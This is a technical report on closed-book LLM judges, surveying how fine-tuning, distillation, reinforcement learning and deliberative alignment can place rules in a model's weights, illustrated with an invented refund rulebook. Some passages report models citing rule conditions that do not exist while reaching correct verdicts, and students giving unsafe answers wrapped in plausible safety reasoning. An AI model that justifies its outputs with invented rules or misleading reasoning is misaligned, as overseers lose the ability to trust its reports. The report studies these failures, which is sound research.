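# Can a Fine-Tuned LLM Judge Apply Written Rules Without Looking Them Up?

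## What a judge model is and how its rules can reach it

An LLM judge is a large language model that evaluates a piece of text or a record of a decision and returns a verdict, a score, or a preference between candidates. Companies use them to check whether customer-service agents follow company policy, and AI developers use them to compare models and sort training data. In *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) define the practice as using language models to evaluate "objects, actions, or decisions based on predefined rules, criteria, or preferences". The rules can be as short as one question, such as whether an article supports a sentence, or as long as a policy manual full of exceptions.

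Most judge models receive their rules as text with each case. A developer can also train a model on the rules, or on cases that someone has graded by them, and then run it without any rule text. This closed-book judge may be faster and cost less to run. But when it passes a bad answer, it is hard to tell whether it misapplied a rule or never learned it, because there is no rule text in its input to check.

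### Inputs, outputs and weights

Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026), in *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, write a judge as a function. In slightly simplified notation it is

verdict = P_θ(x, C)

where x is the material under judgment, C is the context and θ (theta) stands for the model's weights. With one candidate in x, the judge assesses it on its own; with two it compares them, and with more it can rank them. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Generation to Judgment*, sort the possible outputs into scores, rankings and selections. A yes or no is also common.

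The weights are the billions of numbers, set by training, that determine how the model turns input text into output text. They stay fixed while the model is running and are the same for every case it judges. The prompt is the text the model receives for one particular run: the case itself, plus the context of instructions, criteria and worked examples. It does not change the weights, but its contents can matter a great deal. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied only the material they gave to three judges. This made more difference than the choice of judge, even though the judges' prices differed 10- to 17-fold.

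Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. It changes θ, whereas better instructions change C. Fine-tuning can be a small job. In *RubriX*, Paramasivam and Rajkumar (2026) turned an eight-billion-parameter model into a judge by training 62.5 million parameters, most in small add-on modules, which took 2.8 hours on one graphics processor.

A fine-tuned judge is not necessarily a closed-book judge, because it may still need to read the rules. RubriX still needs the text of the marking scheme. So do the judges in *CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), which check contact-centre conversations against a guideline document supplied with each conversation. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got every turn right in under 2% of the healthcare conversations. A copy fine-tuned on 1,400 airline examples did so in 46%. Its training had not covered the healthcare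 guidelines, so it presumably got better at checking a conversation against a document. A closed-book judge needs that skill and must also have memorised the document.

### A rulebook for refunds

A rulebook here means the full set of written rules a judge is meant to apply, including the exceptions and the order in which rules override one another. The invented rulebook below, for grading customer-service agents' replies, is small enough to check by hand.

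- R1: A reply that grants a refund more than 30 days after delivery fails.
- R2: R1 does not apply if the item arrived faulty.
- R3: R2 does not apply if the seller disclosed the fault in writing before the sale.
- R4: A reply that passes but gives no case number scores at most 3 out of 5.

Suppose a customer buys a kettle with a loose lid, a fault the shop's listing mentioned. On day 41 after delivery, the customer asks for a refund, and the agent writes a reply granting it. Day 41 is past the limit, so the reply would fail under R1. R2 would switch R1 off because the kettle arrived faulty, but R3 switches R2 off because the seller had disclosed the fault in writing. R1 therefore applies, and the reply fails. R4 doesn't apply because it concerns only replies that pass.

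For any refund the first three rules reduce to one condition:

fail = late and not (faulty and not disclosed)

If the listing had not mentioned the loose lid, the same reply on the same day would have passed, but it could have scored at most 3 if it lacked a case number. The reply would have failed under R1 alone if the kettle had been in perfect order.

The delivery date, the state of the kettle and the wording of the listing are facts of the case, so they go into the judge's prompt however it gets its rules. A closed-book judge's prompt leaves out only the rules.

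### Four places to keep the rules

**In the weights.** Training has to leave the model behaving as though R1 to R4 were there to read. A rule that affects the output in this way, and goes on doing so when its text is absent, is an internalised rule. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents*, put the goal as a formula:

M_θ(q, I, P) ~ M_θ(q, I)

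Given a query q and general instructions I, the model M should respond the same way without the policy document P as with it. This formula describes agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, but it also applies to judges. Because it compares the model's responses with those it gives when the document is open, a closed-book judge could meet the standard perfectly and still reproduce every mistake the open-book version makes.

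After training, there is little to inspect in the model itself, because the weights are numbers and no group of them is labelled R3. A reader can go through the training examples, if the developer kept them, or put questions to the judge and see how it answers. If the training consisted only of marked cases, it may never have included the rulebook's text. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says that an ordinary safety classifier, which screens messages for harmful content, "never actually sees the safety policy" and has to infer it from the labelled examples.

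The developer can put the rules **in the prompt**, pasting R1 to R4 above each case. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models work like this, taking a policy and a piece of content and returning a classification with the reasoning behind it. A reader can then check the exact wording the judge was given, including which month's version it was, and follow the written reasoning. Some judges also point to specific clauses. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) describes a safety filter that gives a short verdict tied to the policy clauses that the content violates. The record proves that R3 was in the prompt, but not that R3 influenced the verdict.

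**By retrieval.** The rulebook sits in a searchable store, and a search step finds passages that seem relevant to the case and adds them to the prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) named this method in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of about 100 words, turned each chunk and each question into a list of numbers, and gave the model the few chunks whose numbers best matched the question's. They called the store "non-parametric memory", as opposed to the "parametric memory" in the weights, and saw it as an advantage that people can inspect and revise the store directly. They were answering factual questions, where one good passage is often enough. Judging a case can require several rules, and missing one can change the verdict. A search on the kettle case might well return R1 and R2, which are about late refunds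 and faulty goods, but miss R3. The judge would then reason correctly from the rules it had and pass the reply, though anyone who checked the list of retrieved passages could see that R3 was missing.

**Through a rule engine.** A rule engine is a conventional program that applies formally encoded rules to stated facts. For the kettle, it would receive something like "days since delivery: 41; arrived faulty: yes; disclosed in writing: yes", evaluate the condition given above, and return a fail with a list of the rules it used. A reader can inspect the code, the facts and that list, and the same facts will always give the same result. Errors can still occur when someone encodes the rules, or when something, usually a language model, reads the conversation and decides whether a remark about the lid in a product listing counts as written disclosure.

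Real systems mix these arrangements. Liu and colleagues remove the policy document from the prompt but leave a short identifier to help the model recall it. They expect a routing or retrieval system to supply the right identifier. This report covers the measured differences between the arrangements later, after considering why anyone would choose the one that leaves the least to inspect.

### Reasons for leaving the rule text out

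Liu and colleagues report that business policies in agents' prompts can already reach about 50,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), far more than the customer's own words. They also report that training cut their prompts by up to 97.3% on a synthetic benchmark. The saving depends on what else the prompt contains. In τ-bench, a simpler simulation of customer service, the policy makes up roughly 35% of the input, so removing it would leave about two thirds of the prompt.

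OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide gives the lower cost of shorter prompts as a reason for fine-tuning, along with lower delay and the option of using a smaller model. Prompt caching has weakened the cost argument. Providers now store the processed form of text that recurs at the start of many prompts and charge much less to reuse it. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* price table lists Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's leading public model, at $8.00 per million input tokens at the normal rate and $0.20 per million for stored ones. At those prices, a 50,000-token rulebook adds 40 cents to a judgment without caching and one cent with it. The repeated text has to be identical each time, which a rulebook usually is.

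Delay is a better argument for moving the rules into the weights, at least for small judges that have to answer while a customer waits. Paramasivam and Rajkumar timed Qwen3-8B as a judge on marking schemes with five levels. When each level's description grew from 10 to 3,000 tokens, the time per judgment rose from 32 to 516 milliseconds. They had switched caching off, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one. Their own system, which processes each level description once and stores the result, took about 28 milliseconds at every length, so a judge can avoid the delay without having the rules in its weights. Written reasoning also takes time, often more than reading does, so a closed-book judge that reasons at length before each verdict would lose much of the time it had saved.

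A judge that runs offline can still look up its rules, because a rulebook is a text file that can sit on the same machine. Offline use is often given as a reason to go without the rulebook, but going without it helps only where the hardware is too small to handle a long prompt. *RAGAL* (2026) describes a technical-support assistant at a government agency that lets no data leave its premises. The developers could not use a commercial cloud model as judge, so they ran a large model on local machines and gave it the real resolutions of old support tickets to compare with the assistant's answers.

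Some rulebooks are too long to fit in the prompt. Liu and colleagues mention policies that exceed the available length, and the Qwen3-8B judge in the RubriX tests, with room for 32,000 tokens, could hold no more than 20 level descriptions of 1,500 tokens each. This is mostly no longer a problem for large models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* page, which describes the version before the current one, lists room for a million tokens, twenty times the length of the longest policies that Liu and colleagues describe. The limit still matters for small local models, which are also the models people are most likely to fine-tune.

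Teams that want a closed-book judge will increasingly have to train an open model themselves, because OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service, one of the main commercial options. The service no longer accepts new users. Existing customers have until 6 January 2027 to start new training jobs, according to a company email that a customer quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*.

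The remaining case for training rules into a judge is fairly narrow. It applies when a small model must make a very large number of judgments with little time for each. Training can also improve quality. OpenAI acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which reasons directly from the policy. Training can evidently teach a model something about borderline cases that the policy's text leaves open.

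### Holding a rule, applying it, and being able to tell

If a closed-book judge passes the kettle reply, it may not have learned R3, because the training examples contained no disclosed faults. Or it may be able to state R3 correctly when asked but fail to apply it to a loose lid and a product listing. The first problem calls for more training on the rulebook, and the second calls for practice on cases.

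A judge can have a rule in its prompt and still fail to apply it correctly. *SingGuard* (2026), which presents a safety filter for text and images, warns that adding a new policy to the prompt "does not guarantee that the model will adapt its judgment". The CompliBench results support this. Given the guidelines, GPT-5, then a leading model, caught 78% of the violations in the healthcare conversations but judged every turn correctly in only 28% of those conversations. Yang and colleagues examined its errors on violating turns and found that in 70% of them it had matched the turn to the wrong guideline, even though the right one was in the document.

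A user can't always tell from a correct verdict that the judge failed to apply a rule. In the kettle example, a judge that had learned only R1 would correctly fail the reply, and so would a judge that applied all three rules in order. Their verdicts would differ only on a different case, such as a late refund for a fault that nobody disclosed, where the judge that had learned only R1 would wrongly fail a good reply. One of GPT-5's errors in CompliBench also came with a correct verdict. An insurance agent had transferred a caller to a colleague and then closed the call politely. GPT-5 correctly found no violation, but it cited the rule about transfers when the relevant one was about ending calls. Yang and colleagues could see the mistake because their test requires the judge to name the guideline as well as give the verdict, whereas they would have counted a "pass" alone as correct.

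## How fine-tuning puts rules into a model's weights

GPT-5 could reach the right verdict under the wrong guideline because a verdict reveals little about the rule behind it, and this also causes problems in training. Fine-tuning gives a model an input and a target text, measures the probability the model assigns to the target, and adjusts the weights to raise it. The model learns whatever helps it predict the target, so a developer who wants it to learn a rule needs targets that are hard to predict without that rule.

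The main methods differ in the training target they use, or in what they use instead of one. Most of the models in the experiments are agents or assistants that call tools, answer questions or refuse harmful requests. The closest to a judge is a classifier of offensive posts. The results are still relevant to judges, which also have to recall a rule and apply it to a new case, though their answers are usually much shorter.

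### Training on verdicts and on reasons

The simplest training data is a set of graded cases. For a case x with correct verdict v, the penalty that training tries to reduce, called the loss, is

loss = −log P_θ(v | x)

where P_θ(v | x) is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to v after reading x. If the model puts 60% on "fail" for the kettle reply, the loss is 0.51, and at 95% it is 0.05. The formula contains no reference to R1, R2 or R3. If every late refund in the training set happened to fail, the model could get the loss close to zero just by checking the date. To teach R3 this way, a developer needs late refunds for faulty items both with and without a disclosed fault, and they have to be similar enough in other ways that only the disclosure explains the difference.

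Adding the reasons for each verdict to the training target gives the model more to predict. The reasons might be that day 41 is past the limit, that a loose lid is a fault, and that the exception for faults doesn't apply because the listing mentioned the loose lid. The loss covers every token of this explanation, so a model that ignores whether the listing disclosed the fault will keep getting part of it wrong. But explanations of particular cases cover only the rules those cases involve.

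In *Multimodal Policy Internalization for Conversational Agents*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared training on answers alone with training on answers with reasoning, using models that take images as input. In their ClevrPolicy test, the policy is a decision tree written in words, with conditions about the objects in a computer-generated scene. On the hardest trees, which have six levels, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, got 13% right with the tree in its prompt. Without the tree, it got 15% after training on answers alone and 18% after training on answers with reasoning. Reasoning helped more in a second test, GTAPolicy, where the model chooses among 13 tools under 24 rules. The model scored 22% with the policy in the prompt, 41% after training on answers alone and 55% after training on answers with reasoning.

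They also tried leaving the policy in the prompt during training and removing it afterwards, but the results were close to random. When the rules are in the prompt, memorising them does nothing to lower the loss. A developer therefore can't turn an open-book judge, such as the fine-tuned one in CompliBench, into a closed-book judge just by deleting the rules from its prompt.

### Training on the rule text

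Continued pretraining uses the document itself as the target. The model reads the rulebook, often along with paraphrases of it, and learns to predict each token from the ones before:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

Here x_t is the token at position t, x_<t is everything before it, T is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all positions. This objective rewards knowing the rule's wording. Paraphrases make it harder to rely on one wording, but a model could still complete every version of the sentence "R2 does not apply if the seller disclosed" without connecting the rule with a loose lid.

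How much can a model retain from documents it no longer has? Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Inject, Align, Recover*, tested this with three stages of training on a fixed document collection. Inject turns the documents into exercises, such as continuing a document from its opening or rebuilding it from an outline. Align trains the model on questions and answers about the documents. Recover mixes the new weights with the original ones to repair abilities that the training damaged. In its simplest form it computes

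θ_R = θ_0 + λ(θ_IA − θ_0)

where θ_0 stands for the original weights, θ_IA for the weights after Inject and Align, θ_R for the final weights, and λ (lambda) for the share of the change to keep.

On one collection, Qwen3-4B answered 34% of the questions correctly before training, 42% after training on questions and answers alone, and 51% after all three stages. For the larger Qwen3-32B, the figures were 47%, 56% and 63%. These figures include partly correct answers. The staged version still did better in three of four comparisons when Kou and colleagues gave question-and-answer training the same number of tokens as Inject and Align together, so longer training doesn't explain all of the gain. A rulebook is far shorter than these collections, so a judge could probably memorise much more of it. But question-and-answer training alone teaches a model only the facts its questions cover.

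Training severely damaged the model's other abilities. On MMLU, a general exam with four options per question, Qwen3-4B fell from 66% to 9% after question-and-answer training, and the three-stage version reached only 20%. Both scores are below the 25% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the model had stopped answering in the expected form, since the test allowed only ten tokens for an answer. Someone testing a newly trained judge with multiple-choice questions could easily mistake this failure for ignorance of the rules. The damage also depended on the documents. With the second collection, the three-stage version scored 65% on MMLU, almost as high as the original model.

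### Nested conditions and the number of examples

Liu and colleagues tested whether models can apply a policy they have memorised. They built a program called CC-Gen that generates policy documents for imaginary agents, along with databases, tools and user requests. An agent looks up records, computes several values as the policy prescribes, and passes them to a tool that completes the task. One value might be the average of three numbers, and another might be a count of entries above 50. The policies are arbitrary, so common sense is little help, whereas it could help someone guess parts of a refund policy.

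CC-Gen can vary the number of databases, the number of tasks and values, the depth of the if-else conditions and the complexity of the user's request. In the main tests, each policy had five tasks with five values each, and an agent succeeded only if it got every step right. Deeper conditions lowered success rates the most, even with the policy in the prompt. Qwen3-32B completed 82% of tasks when the conditions were one level deep, 62% at two levels and 53% at three. The kettle rules have three levels by this measure: whether the refund is late, whether the item was faulty, and whether the seller disclosed the fault.

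The simpler training method used between 1,000 and 30,000 trajectories, which are complete records of an agent's reasoning, tool calls and results. Each trajectory replaced the policy text with a short identifier, such as "#P12301". The identifier stays in the prompt at test time, so the model isn't working entirely from its weights. For a judge with a single rulebook, the identifier could be a fixed phrase, but a judge with several would depend on the router or retrieval system to supply the right one. If that system supplied the wrong identifier, the judge could apply the wrong rules, and the prompt would contain no policy text to reveal the mistake.

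The second method, category-aware continued pretraining, adds a stage before the trajectories. The model sorts the policy's statements into four types, and then generates training material to suit each:

- Factual statements, such as how many days a refund takes, need accurate recall. The model gets paraphrases and questions.
- Behavioural statements, such as asking for confirmation before changing a booking, need examples of the right conduct.
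- Simple conditions, such as a ban on cancelling a trip that has already begun, need one check.
- Complex conditions, such as a baggage allowance that depends on both membership level and cabin class, need practice on many invented cases.

All types get some paraphrases and questions, but most of the data is practice on conditions, with about 5,000 invented cases for each, which can total 125,000 for a policy with five tasks. The table gives the share of tasks completed, with the number of worked trajectories in brackets.

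| Model and nesting depth | Policy in prompt | Trajectories only (1,000) | Trajectories only (30,000) | Category-aware stage first (1,000) | Category-aware stage first (30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, 1 level | 82% | 3% | 78% | 44% | 80% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2 levels | 62% | 2% | 42% | 27% | 57% |
| Qwen3-32B, 3 levels | 53% | 1% | 36% | 16% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 1 level | 7% | 4% | 98% | 57% | 99% |
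| Qwen2.5-32B, 2 levels | 4% | 3% | 59% | 43% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 3 levels | 1% | 0% | 52% | 36% | 85% |

A thousand trajectories alone barely helped, and deeper nesting made every amount of training less effective. The extra stage helped in all of these conditions, and it helped most when trajectories were scarce. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

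The weaker model ended up far ahead. Qwen2.5-32B could hardly use the policy when it was in the prompt, but after training it completed 85% of the tasks with three levels. Qwen3-32B stayed below its own open-book score at every depth in the table. Liu and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning disrupts the reasoning habits a stronger model already has. In one follow-up test that supports this, they replaced the hand-built reasoning in the trajectories with reasoning Qwen3-32B had written itself, and its score at three levels rose from 47% to 58%, above its open-book 53%. A developer training a capable judge might get better results by having it write its own explanations and keeping the ones that reach the right verdict.

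The table may make closed-book judging look harder than it is. A judge usually gives one verdict, but these agents had to get five values right per task. If errors were independent, completing 47% of tasks would mean getting about 86% of the values right. A judge with that accuracy would still get about one in seven nested conditions wrong.

The invented cases are meant to teach the model to apply rules rather than recall them. Removing them lowered Qwen3-32B's score at three levels from 47% to 44% with 30,000 trajectories, and from 16% to 9% with 1,000. This effect is more modest than the study suggests when it calls the cases crucial for handling complexity. Much of the benefit evidently came from the rest of the material.

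### Doing the task and describing the rules

Liu and colleagues also tested the three-level Qwen3-32B models on policy referral, which means answering questions about the policy's content. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers converted the grades to a 0–100 scale. With the policy in the prompt, the score was 76. Models trained only on trajectories scored 0, however many they had seen. Models that went through the category-aware stage first scored 59 after 1,000 trajectories but 13 after 30,000, even though they had become better at following the policy, with the share of tasks completed rising from 16% to 47%.

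They attribute this to trajectories hard-coding solutions to particular tasks. The zeros may also partly reflect format, since a model fine-tuned only on tool-using records may not answer a plain question sensibly. They avoided the loss by including the category-aware material in the fine-tuning stage along with the trajectories. Referral then stayed between 61 and 68 at every size, and task completion after 30,000 trajectories was 42%. Giving up those five points seems worthwhile for a judge that people will later question about its rules.

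Two tests changed the policy. In the substitution test, the researchers replaced the whole policy with a new one, given in the prompt. Task completion was at most 2% for models trained only on trajectories and 5% to 8% for those with the category-aware stage, compared with 53% for the untrained model reading a policy. In the override test, the prompt listed changes to parts of the learned policy. Models trained only on trajectories failed every task, and those with the category-aware stage completed 25% at best. General instruction-following hardly changed in Liu and colleagues' tests, so a general loss of that ability doesn't explain these failures. Learned rules can evidently interfere with new ones, and *When Context Returns* (2026) reports that even putting the original text back in the prompt often lowers the performance of a model that has internalised it.

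They also tried the method on τ-bench, whose customer-service policy is much less complex. They had only 282 successful trajectories to train on, all produced by Qwen3-32B itself. Of 115 retail tasks, the model completed 31 (27.0%) with the policy in the prompt, 27 (23.5%) after training on trajectories alone, and 33 (28.7%) after the full method. The full method roughly matched putting the policy in the prompt, and two extra tasks are too few to call it better.

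### Context distillation

Context distillation needs no correct answers. One model, the teacher, has the rule text in its prompt, and another, the student, does not. Training pushes the student's output probabilities towards the teacher's. Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, give the usual form of the objective, which is to choose θ_c so as to minimise

E_(x,y)~D_c [ KL( p_θ(y | x, c) ‖ p_θc(y | x) ) ]

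The symbols have these meanings:

- c is the context that the student has to learn, here the rulebook.
- x is a query or case, and y is a response that the teacher wrote for it.
- D_c is the set of such pairs for this context, and E is the average over them.
- θ stands for the teacher's weights. θ_c stands for the student's, which begin as a copy of θ.
- p_θ(y | x, c) is the probability the teacher gives to y after reading the case and the rules. p_θc(y | x) is the probability the student gives to y after reading only the case.
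- KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. KL(p ‖ q) is the sum of p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)) over all possible y, and it is zero when p and q are the same.

Suppose the teacher, with R1 to R4 in its prompt, gives the kettle reply a 95% chance of "fail" and 5% of "pass", while the student gives 60% and 40%. The divergence is 0.33. If training brings the student to 93% and 7%, the divergence falls to 0.003. The target includes the teacher's uncertainty as well as its verdict, so the student can also learn which cases are borderline.

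This form is off-policy, meaning the student trains on text it didn't write. In practice, a developer can fine-tune the student on the teacher's responses. Averaged over many responses, the fine-tuning loss differs from the divergence only by an amount that doesn't depend on the student.

What a model learns from distillation depends heavily on the training cases. Charakorn and colleagues compared distilled students with the original model reading the passage, using a sample of questions about short passages. Students trained on 20 generated questions per passage reached 51% of the original model's score, and those trained on 100 reached 65%. When trained on the test question itself, they reached 99%. This suggests that the students mostly learned what the practice questions covered, so a developer distilling the refund rulebook would need cases that cover every exception.

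In the on-policy version, the student writes the text and the teacher corrects it. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, minimise

L(θ) = E_(x,c)~D, y~π_θ(·|x) [ (1/|y|) Σ KL( π_θ(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π_teacher(· | c, x, y_<t) ) ]

L(θ) is the loss, and θ now stands for the weights of the student, π_θ. The teacher is π_teacher, and D is the training set of cases x and contexts c. The student writes a response y, which is |y| tokens long, after reading only x. The sum runs over every token position t in y, y_<t is the part of y before position t, and the dot stands for all possible next tokens. At each position, the formula compares the student's next-token predictions with those the teacher makes when given the rules and the same unfinished response.

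The student might begin, "The kettle arrived faulty, so the 30-day limit does not apply". The teacher, which has access to R3, would give "does not apply" a low probability at that point because the listing had mentioned the fault. Training then makes the student less likely to make that mistake there. In the off-policy version, the student trains only on the teacher's correct reasoning, so it never gets this correction.

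The teacher and student also swap places in the KL divergence, which changes its value in the kettle example from 0.33 to 0.56. The reversed form grows quickly when the student gives high probability to an answer the teacher considers unlikely, while the original form grows when the student gives too little probability to an answer the teacher rates as likely. A small student that can't fully imitate the teacher will therefore tend to concentrate on the teacher's most probable answers, whereas off-policy training would push it to spread its probability more widely.

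The classifier of offensive posts comes from this study. It decides whether a post is offensive or hateful and explains why. Llama-3.1-8B got 71% right without the instructions and 75% with them in the prompt. After distillation, it got 77% (off-policy) and 80% (on-policy) without the instructions. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B got 31% without the instructions, 70% with them, and 83% after either kind of distillation. In a separate test of forgetting, medical accuracy was about four points higher after on-policy training than after off-policy training.

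The student models may have outperformed their teacher partly because they practised on posts from the same datasets as the test, which reading instructions doesn't provide. Ye and colleagues also averaged the three saved versions of each model that did best on the test itself, which inflates the distilled models' scores. The instructions were general. They told the model to separate fact from opinion, notice sarcasm and hostile tone, consider other perspectives and format its answer, but they didn't define hate speech. The experiment is good evidence that distillation can move a judge's general instructions into its weights, but it didn't test exceptions like R3.

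### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to the same case and receives a score for each. Training makes responses with above-average scores more probable and the rest less probable. This lets the model learn from its own errors without a worked example of the right reasoning. But if the score depends only on the verdict, a lucky guess gets the same score as a correct application of R3. Developers can also reward a judge for consistent verdicts on related cases.

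Complex rules cause another difficulty, because if the model never reaches the right answer, there is nothing to reinforce. Wang and colleagues address this with PolicyRollout, in which the model writes half of its responses with the policy in the prompt and half without. Training then treats all of them as though the model had written them without the policy. This gives the model more successful attempts to learn from while still training it to answer without the policy. PolicyRollout is part of a three-stage method that starts with the policy text and continues with worked reasoning. The table shows accuracy without the policy in the prompt, using GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

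| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Six-level trees, text only | Six-level trees with example images | Tool rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked reasoning | 18% | 14% | 55% |
| Policy text, then reasoning | 23% | 27% | 65% |
| Reasoning, then reinforcement learning | 47% | 65% | 72% |
| All three stages | 56% | 81% | 79% |
| All three stages with PolicyRollout | 66% | 85% | 81% |

Another algorithm, DAPO, raised the best result on the text-only trees to 78%. Claude 4 Sonnet, a much larger model, got 90% on those trees just by reading them, but only 56% on the tool rules. Reinforcement learning brought the largest gains on the trees, where the model has to follow one condition after another. The policy text helped too, especially when reinforcement learning followed.

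Adding reinforcement learning after training on worked reasoning made many more answers correct but barely improved the reasoning behind them. The researchers counted how often the models' reasoning on the trees referred to each numbered condition, and compared these counts with those in correct reasoning. The average difference was 39.7 before reinforcement learning and 38.7 after it, and the models still cited conditions that don't exist in the policy. With the full three-stage method, the difference fell to 7.1. A judge trained only on rewards for correct verdicts could likewise become fairly accurate while citing rules that aren't in its rulebook.

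The three-stage models also handled changed rules better than Liu and colleagues' agents. When the prompt contained altered conditions, the best versions scored 59% on the text-only trees, 85% on the trees with images and 63% on the tool rules. The tests are too different to compare the numbers directly, but the results suggest that internalising old rules doesn't inevitably make new ones difficult to apply.

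### Networks that turn a document into a weight update

All these methods need a new round of training for each rulebook. Doc-to-LoRA does most of the work in advance by training a second network, called a hypernetwork, that reads a document and produces a change to the first model's weights. The change takes the form of a LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. For a weight matrix W, the new matrix is

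W′ = W + αBA

where A and B are much smaller matrices and α (alpha) sets the size of the change. The hypernetwork produces A and B. It learns to do so from a large collection of documents and questions, using the off-policy distillation objective. What training rewards here is a weight change that makes the first model respond as though the document were in its prompt.

On a test that requires combining facts from long documents, Doc-to-LoRA took 0.2 seconds per document and reached 86% of the open-document score. Ordinary distillation with 25 generated questions took nearly eight minutes and reached 75%. In another test, the hypernetwork had to store a four-digit number hidden in irrelevant text. It had trained on texts of at most 256 tokens, but it was nearly perfect on texts of up to about 40,000 tokens, five times the length the first model can read.

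A company that changed its refund limit could, in principle, update this kind of judge in under a second. But Charakorn and colleagues tested the method on questions about documents, and its performance varied with the type of question. It reached 81% of the open-document score on questions whose answer is a phrase in the passage, and 66% on questions that require counting or arithmetic. Judges have to do more than find phrases, and the tests didn't include a policy with exceptions.

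### Deliberative alignment

OpenAI's safety training for the o-series, its first family of reasoning models, is the best-known case of training a model to recall a specification that is absent from its prompt. *Deliberative alignment* (OpenAI, 2024) describes teaching these models the text of the company's safety specifications and training them to reason about the relevant parts before they answer. Like a closed-book judge, such a model has to decide which rule applies to a request and what the rule implies.

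Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) describe the steps of deliberative alignment in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*. A developer collects harmful and harmless prompts and labels each with a safety category. A strong reasoning model receives each prompt with the policies for its category, then writes its reasoning and a response. The developer removes the policies, uses another model to filter out poor examples, and fine-tunes the student model on the rest. These steps are essentially off-policy context distillation with written reasoning. Reinforcement learning often follows, in which a judge model with access to the specification helps train the student to work without it. BlueDot, which teaches courses on AI safety, explains that the judge supplies the reward by scoring responses against the specification.

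An open version of the method needed only 1,000 training examples. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025) wrote policies for eight categories of harm and gave the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 41,000 harmful requests to answer, each with the relevant policy. GPT-4o then scored each example for safety, use of the relevant rules and sound reasoning. Only 2,368 examples got full marks on all three, and the researchers kept 1,000 of those. Training on them raised the average safety of five models by 40% and lowered their reasoning scores by 1.1%. One eight-billion-parameter model went from 56% safe responses to 95% after about 45 minutes of training on eight GPUs.

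Producing this took 1,000 examples, while 30,000 trajectories left Qwen3-32B at 36% on three-level policies. This is probably because a language model's original training already covers a good deal about hate speech and fraud. The examples mainly teach the model to use that knowledge before it answers. Its original training wouldn't include how to compute the values in a CC-Gen policy. Company rulebooks fall in between, since a model can infer that a faulty kettle calls for a refund but not that the limit is 30 days.

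What a model learned earlier can also conflict with the new rules. Pathmanathan and Huang trained six student models on reasoning from a range of teachers and found that unsafe behaviour from before the training persisted. Unsafe answers often came with plausible reasoning about safety, and they resembled the original model's output more closely than safe answers did. The problem remained after reinforcement learning, and larger teachers didn't always produce safer students.

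The behaviour was also unstable. For many of the requests that a student first answered unsafely, more than half of eight further answers were safe. The researchers therefore generated eight answers and chose the one whose internal representation was least like the original model's, which reduced the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on average, depending on the benchmark. A closed-book refund judge might be similarly inconsistent, applying R3 in some runs and in others the ordinary idea that someone with a faulty kettle deserves their money back. Running it several times on the same case would reveal some of this inconsistency, but would use up much of the time saved by leaving out the rulebook.

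## Testing a judge's rules with true/false and multiple-choice questions

Running a judge several times on one case can reveal inconsistency, but a judge that never learned R3 may pass the kettle reply every time. To find out which rules a judge has learned, a developer can give it probe questions, which are true/false or multiple-choice questions with a fixed correct answer. Recall items test whether the judge knows a rule's content, and application items test whether it knows what the rule implies for a given case. A program can mark both against an answer key, so large tests take little effort.

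### The nearest studies

Searches of arXiv found no study that put true/false or multiple-choice questions about the rules to a fine-tuned judge working without them. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compares six fine-tuned judges with the models they came from and reports that fine-tuning generally made their judgments more robust. But those judges had trained on preferences between answers, and the comparison didn't test whether they knew a set of written rules. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics (lists of marking criteria), treats internalised rubrics as a future direction. It warns that a model that follows a rubric in its prompt may not follow it once the rubric is removed.

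The closest evidence is from *Evaluating Large Language Model Performance on International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Compliance*, in which Thomas, Shum and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on a code that runs to hundreds of pages. One was LLaMarine, a 70-billion-parameter model its developers had fine-tuned on maritime regulations. It isn't a judge, but it had to answer 520 multiple-choice questions about the code without seeing the code's text. The questions came from a training course for shipping staff, and more than 90% had four options with one correct answer.

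LLaMarine scored 35.7%, and Llama 3.3, a general model of the same size, scored 36.3%. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because LLaMarine builds on the older Llama 3.1 and its training covered maritime regulation broadly, not this code in particular. Still, a developer can't assume that training a model on a field's regulations will teach it one specific rulebook. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 95.8% with no special training. Thomas and colleagues estimate that people average 83.8% straight after the course.

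Scores varied widely between parts of the code. Across all models, they were 82–85% on the easiest topics, such as documentation, but only about 50% on where to stow goods and which goods to keep apart on board. Experts rate errors in stowage and separation as the most dangerous. A refund judge could similarly do well overall but fail on disclosed faults, so its developer should report a score for each rule.

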